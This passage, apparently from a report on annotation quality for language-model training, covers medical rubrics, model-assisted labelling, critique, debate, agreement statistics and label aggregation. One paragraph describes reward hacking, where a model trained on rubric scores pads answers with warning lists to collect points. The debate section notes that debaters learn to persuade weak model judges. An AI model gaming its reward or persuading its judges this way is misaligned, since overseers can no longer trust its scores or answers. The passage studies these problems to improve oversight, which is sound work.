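Papers differ on how to treat a negative score. Ravichandran and colleagues raise it to zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) reports that the official protocol leaves it negative for an individual conversation. The choice matters a lot for training, because if negative scores become zero, answer A earns the same score as a blank answer.

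The points are also a matter of judgement. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because physicians set the points by hand without a stated reason, and because nothing ties the criteria to the strength of the medical evidence. Raising the warning signs from 5 points to 10 would lower answer B's score from 0.75 to 0.60, and it is hard to say which value is right.

An answer can also make up for missing something important by earning points for minor things. ClinConsensus, which covers Chinese clinical cases, has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them. But an answer can still pass without the most important advice.

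A rubric also can't penalise a mistake that its writer didn't foresee. Suppose a third answer advises against the combination, names muscle damage, lists the warning signs and then recommends erythromycin instead. It scores 20 out of 20, but erythromycin belongs to the same class of antibiotics, and the simvastatin label rules it out too. An annotator who only follows the rubric would approve this answer, probably with more confidence than without the rubric.

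Finally, the model that applies the criteria makes mistakes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated HealthBench's check of its grader, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 replies that physicians had also marked. The grader's macro-F1, which measures how well its "met" and "not met" verdicts match the physicians', was 0.71. A perfect score of 1 was impossible because physicians sometimes disagreed about the same reply. The check covered only the 34 consensus criteria, so it doesn't show how well the grader applies the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, which make up most of HealthBench's criteria.

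### Rubrics as a training reward

In a small experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) used rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, with 402 prompts that had about seven expert-curated criteria each. The average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Running the model that graded the answers cost about $12. The reported gain is probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best of ten saved versions of the trained model using those same held-out prompts.

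Writing the criteria is the expensive part, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had models do it for medical and scientific questions. The models turned each reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. This works around the shortage of specialists only if the reference answers are right. If the reference were a generalist's version of answer A, the rubric might list "reassures the patient that the drugs can be combined" as essential, and training would reward every answer that gave that reassurance.

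*RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human-written ones on HealthBench and found that, without examples or extra training, the models' criteria shared few words with the human ones and matched their meaning only moderately. Adding a few examples to the prompt increased the similarity a little, and training on human-written rubrics increased it more. Similarity is an imperfect test, because a model could write a good criterion that no physician had thought of. But *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites another benchmark, RubricBench, that also showed a persistent gap between experts' and models' rubrics.

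ConRub-Med tries to narrow the gap by having several models write criteria independently and looking for agreement between them. This should remove one model's odd criteria, but not a misconception that the models share. *Health-SCORE* (2026) keeps specialists more closely involved by extracting general criteria from rubrics people have written and reusing them for new questions. Models trained this way improved on experts' criteria for individual questions, but general criteria are likely to miss details such as the danger of erythromycin.

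Training on rubric scores also rewards a model for collecting easy points. If drug rubrics often reward warning signs, the model can learn to add a list of them to every answer about medicines, whether or not the patient needs one. Health-SCORE identifies this risk, known as reward hacking, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which is about the same problem, proposes broader rubrics. Annotators who compare whole answers may notice that the lists have become tiresome, but a model that grades one criterion at a time isn't checking for that.

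### Searching and using models under a protocol

Developers can combine several of these aids, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* did to clean up 40 million existing preference pairs. For each pair that annotators were to check, models first described the task, labeled whether it had an objective answer and how controversial it was, and wrote a short guideline for judging it. The annotators then had to use a search engine to check factual claims, and they had a model run any code. They could also consult current models, but could not leave the decision to them.

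Fewer than 20 annotators did this work over about nine months. They spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, far less time than the specialists in the long-answer study spent on each question. Each pair cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

To see which parts of the protocol helped, the researchers had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help, and trained a reward model on each. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks. The average rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 with the models' descriptions and guidelines, and to 74.2 with the full protocol. The three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before this work, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels may not be real, but the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol probably is. The protocol added search and model assistance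 together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

In another experiment, labels from models alone added only 0.1 points, while human checking added 2.3. Showing the models similar pairs that people had already labelled improved their labels by 0.9 points.

The researchers also labelled the human-checked pairs again in several ways and counted how often the new labels matched the original ones:

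| How the pairs were labelled | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human curation and similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Models helped much more on objective pairs, where there is something to look up or run, than on matters of taste. But the comparison favours the assisted methods. The team's own annotators had used models and search engines to produce the original labels, and the examples came from the same collection. If a model had misled the annotators the first time, repeating the mistake would count as agreement. No specialists checked the labels independently. The researchers acknowledge that non-specialists couldn't easily judge some of the pairs, and say that models with tools were the only practical option unless they paid for experts.

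To extend the labels to millions more pairs, they trained one reward model only on the human-checked labels. They kept an existing label if it agreed with this model and with either the model judges or their best other reward model. They also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones.

The published comparisons cover accuracy and agreement, but not annotators' confidence. Models marked answers to many objective questions as correct or incorrect before an annotator read them, which was meant to save time but can make annotators overconfident. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers also saw a model's verdict first, and doing their own research mostly made them more confident in it.

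### Criticism written by a model

A model can point out possible faults in an answer and leave the annotator to check them, instead of giving a verdict. For answer A, it might write, "This doesn't consider whether clarithromycin changes how the body breaks down simvastatin." An annotator who has never heard of CYP3A4 can then search for that interaction.

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether a model, CriticGPT, could help contractors review code. Contractors inserted bugs into code and described them, so the researchers knew which mistakes the model should find. CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. Reviewers can check a reported bug relatively easily by running the code, but a generalist would find it much harder to rule out a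 drug interaction that a model had made up.

Better models don't necessarily make answers easier for annotators to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research finding that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. Annotators end up better off only if the models' criticism improves faster than their answers become harder to criticise.

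Recchia and colleagues tested a related aid. Half of their 106 freelancers also received about six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, one question involved looking up the exact meaning of one word. Specialists judged that when GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one of its questions was likely to lead a non-specialist towards the right answer, though often fewer than half were useful.

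The suggestions didn't help. Freelancers who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, and the difference could easily be chance. Among the 67 people in the first round, those with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse. The second round, which paid a bonus for correct answers, showed no significant difference. Someone given six things to check may spend twenty minutes on five that don't matter. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

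Letting annotators question a model freely has also had mixed results. In another of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, 192 people answered four questions each before and after chatting with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. On average, people's confidence in the model's answer rose by the equivalent of a move from 50% to 69% when the answer was wrong, and from 50% to 82% when it was right. So people could tell good answers from bad ones to some extent, but not well enough to do better than the model.

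In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the model had originally picked the wrong one. In about 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from its replies. In 20 others, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions is a sensible way to question an unreliable model, but it works less well when the model is consistently wrong.

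Results were more encouraging in an earlier experiment, from 2022, where people working with a model were more accurate than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that participants mostly gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This improves accuracy as long as people know things the model doesn't, which is less common with current models.

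### Two models arguing opposite sides

In a debate, two models defend different answers and the annotator decides which is right. One might argue that clarithromycin and simvastatin can be taken together because they treat different conditions. The other could reply that clarithromycin stops the body from breaking down simvastatin, and ask its opponent to explain why the drug label forbids the combination. The annotator doesn't need to know any pharmacology if they can see that the first model has no good reply. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. It fails if a false answer has an equally persuasive defence, for example that many patients have taken both drugs without noticing any harm.

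Researchers proposed debate in 2018, and the first experiments gave mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer difficult questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debates did help when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and training or selecting debaters to be more persuasive improved the results. Without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat asking a model judge for the answer directly. Later work suggests that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

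Part of the benefit may come from just seeing a case for both sides. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, half of the participants read the model's argument for each option before they chatted with it. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer and were more often right when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The extra reading may still be worthwhile if it helps annotators catch rare mistakes, which are the ones developers most need them to catch. Reading both arguments also addresses the objection about confidence more directly than a search does, since annotators have to read at least one argument against what they already believe.

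Carro and colleagues tested debate with much stronger models. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. The human judges had no expertise in the subject, and roughly half started with a false belief about it. Other judges heard a single model, which argued for the true statement in half the cases and the false one in the rest.

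Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single model, their accuracy was essentially unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, but they became more confident. An annotator who reads one fluent answer and its explanation is in a similar position.

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is low for a choice between two statements. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges ending up right, and 92 people guessing at random could do as well. Many judges seem to have dropped a wrong belief after the debate without reliably adopting the right one. GPT-5.2 picked the true statement 85% of the time before reading any debate. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists verified them.

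Judges who were confident after reading a debate were right more often. Of all the judges who had read one, including those who went on to discuss it in groups, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could keep only the confident labels, but about a quarter of them would still be wrong.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people often have strong opinions. People were right 70.1% of the time with debate, while model judges given human backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. One possible implication is that models could replace the human judge as well.

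Carro and colleagues' results with model judges are a reason not to do so automatically. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, no better than guessing. GPT-5.2 may have benefited because it could follow the arguments and knew enough to test them. A small model can be persuaded by the wrong side of the same debate, and if its verdicts serve as the reward, the debaters will learn to persuade it.

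## Checking labels and combining them

Some labels are wrong even when annotators had help. Developers usually start checking by having two or more people label the same pairs and counting how often they agree. This needs no specialist, and it catches carelessness well because careless people rarely make the same mistake, but it's much worse at catching mistakes that annotators share.

### What kappa measures

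Two people who label pairs by tossing coins will agree about half the time, so a raw agreement rate makes labels look better than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Annotators who label at random score about 0, and those who agree on every item score 1.

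Suppose two annotators can't check the answers and like a confident tone. Each independently picks the more confident answer in 90% of pairs. That answer is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and it is correct half the time. The annotators agree on 82% of pairs, because both pick the confident answer in 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both pick the other one in 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Each picks the left-hand answer half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.32/0.50, or 0.64. Many researchers would call that good, but the annotators' accuracy is 50%, the same as the coin-tossers'.

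The developer can learn more from these labels by recording each one as "confident" or "hesitant" instead of "left" or "right". Chance agreement then rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0, because the annotators' shared preference for confident answers accounts for all of their agreement. This also works for length or any other cue that a program can measure. It shows which cues annotators follow, but checking whether those cues lead them to the right answer requires someone who knows the subject.

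In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out that, in the extreme case, two annotators who always choose the wrong one of two labels have a kappa of 1, which means perfect agreement. They also note that annotators are more likely to make the same mistakes on difficult items. In one project, annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones.

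Kappa can also be low when most labels are right. If 5% of answers contain a dangerous claim, and two annotators each judge 90% of the dangerous answers and 90% of the safe ones correctly, they agree 82% of the time but kappa is only about 0.25. This is because most answers are safe, which puts chance agreement at 76%. The low kappa is still a useful warning, since the annotators' 90% accuracy is below the 95% that someone would get by marking every answer as safe.

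For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Cohen's kappa is designed for two annotators. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Fleiss' kappa when more than two annotators label every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when each annotator labels only some of the items.

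### Gold questions

A developer can measure annotators' accuracy by mixing gold questions, which specialists have labeled, into the ordinary work. The two annotators above would get 90% right where the correct answer is the confident one and 10% right where it isn't. From that gap, the developer could tell that they are unreliable because they usually pick the confident answer, whether or not it is correct.

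This only works if the gold set contains enough pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The easiest gold pairs to write have one good answer and one obviously bad one, but they mainly test whether someone is paying attention. Suppose the pass mark is 16 out of 20. If the confident answer is correct in 18 of the 20 pairs, about three quarters of annotators who behave like those two will pass. If it is correct in only 10, they will almost never pass, while someone who is right 90% of the time, whether or not the confident answer is correct, will pass about 96% of the time. The simvastatin pair would make a good gold question because its correct answer is the less appealing one.

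It makes sense to draw gold pairs from the same questions and models as the ordinary work, so that annotators can't spot them, and to build a separate set for each field. Two specialists should label each pair without seeing each other's choices, and the developer should keep only the pairs they agree on. At the rates used earlier, two specialist labels cost $37, so labeling 200 candidate pairs costs $7,400.

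Twenty gold questions are enough to catch someone who is guessing, but not to rank two decent annotators. An annotator who gets 16 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 58% to 92%. For one who gets 80 of 100 right, the range is 71% to 87%.

Gold questions also become less useful over time, because annotators remember them and talk to one another. Someone who labels 40 pairs a day, 5% of them gold, sees two gold pairs a day and would see all 200 in a pool within 100 working days. A developer can add new pairs regularly and retire any whose pass rate rises well above that of new pairs of similar difficulty. If reliable annotators keep failing the same gold question, a specialist should recheck it, since the gold label may be wrong.

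### Raising agreement by removing labels

A developer with several labels for each item can also drop the ones that disagree with the rest. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), also at NVIDIA, did this in *HelpSteer2*. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The researchers then kept the three ratings that agreed most.

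The vendor, Scale AI, had at least two people review each annotation and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. It also worked with the researchers to clarify the guidelines, for example on how to rate helpfulness when the user's instructions are unclear. After these measures, weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. The researchers then removed about 10% of the samples, those with prompts on which the remaining ratings still differed by more than two points, and kappa reached 0.791. By the end, about half of all annotations had been removed.

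Clearer guidelines probably improved the labels, but keeping only the closest ratings raises agreement even when annotators are guessing. With two options, at least three of any five labels match, so the three that are kept agree perfectly even if all five were chosen at random. On a five-point scale, keeping the closest three of five random ratings still gives a weighted kappa of about 0.82.

The effect in HelpSteer2 would be smaller, because only contested answers had five ratings, and the average of 3.41 ratings per answer implies that these were about one in five. Wang and colleagues report the combined result of all their measures, so it is unclear how much of the rise reflects better labels. A developer could find out by having annotators label a fresh sample under the new guidelines and calculating kappa before removing anything.

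Wang and colleagues filtered the later HelpSteer3-Preference dataset in a similar way. For each sample, they kept the three preferences that agreed most, and they excluded the sample if even those differed by more than two points. Weighted kappa in the remaining data was 0.890 overall and ranged from 0.857 for the multilingual subset to 0.897 for code. They credit strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering, but don't separate their effects. The filtering may also partly explain why specialists in the STEM subset (0.894) and annotators in the general subset (0.896) seemed to agree equally well, because it removes the largest disagreements from both.

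Agreement is much lower before filtering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, used the individual HelpSteer2 annotations, including those left out of the published dataset. They inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between the two helpfulness ratings and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. For MultiPref, another preference dataset, it was 0.268. The filtered preference version of HelpSteer2 has a kappa of 0.878. The comparison isn't exact, because subtracting one rating from another combines the errors in both, but most readers who see 0.878 would not guess that the underlying judgements disagreed so often.

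*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that isolated the effect of filtering. In it, 33 people on a graduate computer science course compared 720 pairs of answers, with two people on each pair. Removing the pairs with the largest disagreements, roughly an eighth of the total, raised agreement (weighted kappa) from 0.43 to 0.72 without changing any labels.

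The same people also rated the answers one at a time. Only about a quarter of the items highly contested in one format were also highly contested in the other. So a developer who filters out "ambiguous" items is partly filtering out the effects of how the question was asked.

Filtering is riskiest when one annotator knows more than the rest. If four generalists prefer answer A in the simvastatin pair and a pharmacist prefers B, the filter drops the pharmacist's label and keeps three of the generalists' wrong labels. If this happens often, the vendor may remove the pharmacist as unreliable. Sending contested items to a specialist instead of discarding them costs more, but a specialist's label is most useful on those items.

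### Majority voting

The simplest way to combine labels is to take the one that most annotators chose. If each of three annotators is right with probability $p$ and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term covers the case where all three annotators are right, and the second covers the three ways exactly two can be right. Majority voting raises accuracy when each annotator is right more than half the time and lowers it when each is right less than half the time. If each of the three is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If each is right 35% of the time, the majority is right only 28.2% of the time, or 23.5% with five annotators.

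Majority voting can raise overall accuracy while making labels on specialised questions less accurate. Suppose 15% of the questions in a batch are specialised, and generalists are right 90% of the time on the ordinary questions and 35% of the time on the specialised ones. A single label is then right 82% of the time overall, and a majority of three is right 87% of the time. The developer collects three times as many labels and sees an improvement, but accuracy on the specialised questions drops from 35% to 28%.

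The gain on ordinary questions also depends on annotators making mistakes independently. If all three trust the same misleading website, their votes count for little more than one, and accuracy stays near 90%. A developer can reduce this problem by recruiting people with different backgrounds, but that doesn't help if they all lack the same knowledge.

### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative in 1979 for combining patient histories that several doctors had taken. Their method estimates the annotators' reliability and the true labels together. Passonneau and Carpenter argue that a developer learns far more about a dataset from it than from an agreement score.

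A common way to run it starts from the majority vote as a first guess at the true labels. From that guess, the program estimates how common each label is and tabulates how each annotator labels, such as how often they call an answer faulty when it is faulty and when it is sound. It then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label. The program repeats the two steps, using the new probabilities in place of the first guess, until the results stop changing.

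The recalculation uses Bayes' rule. For an item with true label $k$ and labels $y_j$ from annotators $j$,

$$P(k \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common label $k$ is overall, and $\theta_{j,k,y_j}$ is how often annotator $j$ gives the label $y_j$ when the truth is $k$.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case in which this overrules the majority. Applied to answers that may contain an error, with 20% of all answers faulty, their numbers would look like this:

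| Annotator | Flags faulty answers | Flags sound answers | Verdict on this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Faulty |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Faulty |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Sound |

If the answer is faulty, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or 0.00975. If it is sound, the product is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. The probability that the answer is faulty is the first number divided by the sum of the two, about 11%, although two of the three annotators flagged it. Those two flag many sound answers, so their flags are weak evidence, while the third, who didn't flag it, rarely misses an error. The probability is also low because few answers are faulty, but even if half were, it would be only 34%.

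The method can make use of an annotator who is biased in a known direction, and it ignores one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. It can even learn from someone who is nearly always wrong, by reversing their labels, provided the other annotators are good enough to reveal the errors.

That condition fails when most annotators share an error. Suppose there are 100 pairs in which the more confident answer is correct half the time. Four generalists always choose the confident answer, and a pharmacist always chooses the correct one. The program starts with the majority vote, which marks the confident answer as correct in all 100 pairs. Measured against those labels, the generalists look perfect and the pharmacist looks right only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The program therefore gives her labels no weight, so the next round changes nothing. It ends up assigning 100%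 probability to all 100 labels, even though 50 are wrong.

Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the method can't tell right answers from wrong ones if too many annotators always answer wrongly, though they saw no sign of this in their data. Their annotators chose the meanings of everyday English words in context, with up to 25 people labelling each sentence. The results were good and cost less than half as much as the conventional approach with trained annotators. But fluent speakers already know what most everyday words mean, so the experiment is little guide to questions on which most annotators are ignorant.

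A developer can avoid this problem by estimating each annotator's table from the gold questions alone and then applying Bayes' rule to the other pairs. In the example, a balanced set of gold questions would show that the generalists are right half the time and the pharmacist is always right, so her labels would decide every pair. Since reliability varies by subject, a mixed batch needs a separate table for each field, which takes more gold questions. The tables can also help the developer decide how much weight to give each label in training.

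### When specialists disagree

All these methods assume that a correct label exists and that specialists can supply it. But specialists often disagree, and it isn't always clear what their disagreement means.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each recording whether a model's reply met one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of reply and criterion, nearly all of which were judged by exactly two physicians. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians would often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, works out at roughly 0.37.

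Little of this disagreement came from unusually strict or lenient physicians. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion for 15.8%. The researchers attribute the remaining 81.8% to the particular case, but that share doesn't measure disagreement alone, because it also includes real differences between replies that meet a criterion and replies that don't. When they analysed disagreement directly, the criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of it. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A program also couldn't predict from the text which cases would divide physicians.

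Another group of physicians had classified some of the conversations by kind of uncertainty. Where the uncertainty came from missing context or ambiguous wording, the disagreement rate was 28.0%. Where medicine had no settled answer, it was 13.4%, almost the same as for conversations with no uncertainty (13.2%). This is plausible because two physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear and that the reply should say so, but if a question leaves out the patient's age and other medicines, each physician may picture a different patient.

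Adding those details to the question could therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently. None of them judged the same case twice, so HealthBench can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined samples they had classed as atypical repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

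Mental health responses are harder still to rate consistently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models, including GPT-5. After a 90-minute group practice session, they used eight five-point scales with written descriptions of each point. Reliability was measured by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

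The lowest value was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another gave 170 of the 360 a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

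Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help. The psychiatrists understood the scales, and persuading them to agree might only produce conformity. As one of them put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." This doubt seems right about the underlying disagreement, but less so about the scores. A rubric that stated whether a response needs an explicit reminder would have removed much of the gap on this scale. Somebody would still have to decide whether to require the reminder, but the developer could do so openly instead of by averaging scores.

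The low correlations also exaggerate how far apart the ratings were. If most responses are about equally good, their ratings vary little, and even small disagreements make reliability look poor. Ratings differed from the psychiatrists' mean by about half a point on average. The difference was largest for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, at about 0.6 points, and smallest for those about ADHD, at 0.46.

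The account of the three outlooks also needs some caution. The paper describes 5 as the best mark on every scale but later treats high marks on the two harm scales as signs of greater harm, so it is unclear whether the strictest psychiatrist thought the responses the most harmful or the least. The study also had only three raters, all trained in the United States, so although it shows that trained specialists can disagree consistently, it doesn't show how common this is.

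### Error, ambiguity and difference of view

Only some disagreements in preference data are mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators favoured opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. They read samples of the opposing pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause.

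| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Question open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The other four categories involve refusals. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long while the other was 53. Neither length is wrong, and a majority label would record only which answer was more popular with the annotators who happened to see the pair.

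Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences. This is convincing for the necklace example, but their figures for errors are probably too low for specialised questions, because the researchers could only count errors they noticed. Someone without pharmacological training might attribute a split vote on the simvastatin pair to tone. They also studied only pairs on which annotators disagreed, so the figures leave out mistakes that every annotator made.

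Kraus and Kroll suggest deciding in advance how to interpret disagreement between annotators, based on the type of task. Disagreement is a mistake when anyone can observe the answer, such as how often a name appears in a document. If the judgement depends on people's beliefs and experience, such as whether a text is sexist, the disagreement is worth recording. Other tasks fall in between, because guidelines can define them fairly well but still leave room for reasonable doubt. A small pilot can show which disagreements go away when the instructions improve.

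Instructions can also be too strict. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project that defined television violence so tightly that its annotators agreed well. However, the annotators put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series full of fights, a result few viewers would have accepted.

Their scale has no obvious place for the simvastatin question, which has a definite answer that most annotators can't observe. If a developer treats the question as a matter of opinion because annotators disagree, the wrong answer counts as a legitimate view. A safer approach is to have a specialist look for a factual error first, and to call the disagreement a difference of view only if the specialist finds none.

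| Source of disagreement | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A specialist or a reliable source settles the matter | Correct the label |
| Ambiguous question | Annotators agree once they have the missing detail | Add the detail, or reward answers that ask for it |
| Difference of view | Annotators repeat their choices and give defensible reasons | Keep the labels separate, or choose a standard and state it |
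| No stable preference | The same annotator chooses differently the next time | Record a tie or leave the pair out |

These tests take time, so a developer would apply them to a sample of the contested pairs. A disagreement will sometimes have more than one cause, for example when a question is ambiguous and one annotator has also misread it.

### Labels without a preference behind them

The last row of the table concerns a problem that comparing annotators can't reveal. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many respondents gave nearly unrelated answers to the same policy question when interviewers asked it again months later. Other people form a preference only when asked, from whatever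 they happen to notice. Annotators who must choose between two answers may do either.

The researchers looked for signs of this in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated a standard reply to "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the cases reflected no real preference, 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot, and four came from apparent confusion about the task. Only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view.

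These shares don't show how common unstable labels are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers used the content of each exchange to judge whether a real preference was likely, and then reported that content predicted the category.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful requests were from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version. People who failed attention checks had already been excluded, so general carelessness is unlikely to explain all of this. But the result comes from only three pairs of equivalent requests.

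Inconsistent annotators also rated requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Leaving them out changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable labels don't simply cancel out. The difference in ratings may also arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators would favour people who rate almost everything as harmful.

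The format of the question also affects the labels. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, the same person compared two answers directly and, at another time, rated each one separately. The preference implied by the ratings matched the direct choice only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, which suggests that many of those preferences were weak. Offering "no preference" and "I can't judge this" as separate options would let annotators avoid reporting weak preferences as strong ones, and the developer could use the second option to find pairs that need a specialist.

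Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of items as a cheap check. For 10,000 pairs, that means 500 extra labels, which cost about $2,600 at the generalist rate used earlier. The repeats should come in a later session with the answers in the opposite order, so that annotators don't just remember their choice. Repeats detect inconsistency, which is a different fault from the one gold questions detect. A generalist who chooses an answer because it sounds confident will probably choose it again a month later, and so pass this check.

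## How errors in the labels pass into the trained model

Some wrong labels pass every check, and the developer trains the model on them. The damage depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether they are wrong in the same way.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose many annotators compare a right answer with a wrong one, and a share $p$ of them choose the right one. Let $\Delta$ be the reward model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. The Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator chooses the right answer is $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, so the average training loss is

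$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$. The loss is therefore lowest where the predicted probability equals the observed share, which happens at

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 90% of annotators choose the right answer, the fitted gap is ln(9), or about 2.2. If they also click the wrong button a quarter of the time, the right answer's share drops to 70% and the gap to 0.85, but the right answer still scores higher. Slips like these shrink the gap but can't reverse it unless they affect more than half of the labels.

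If 65% of annotators choose the wrong answer because it sounds better, $p$ is 0.35 and the gap is -0.62. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. With 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about -1.03 to -0.21, and with 10,000 labels it runs from -0.66 to -0.58.

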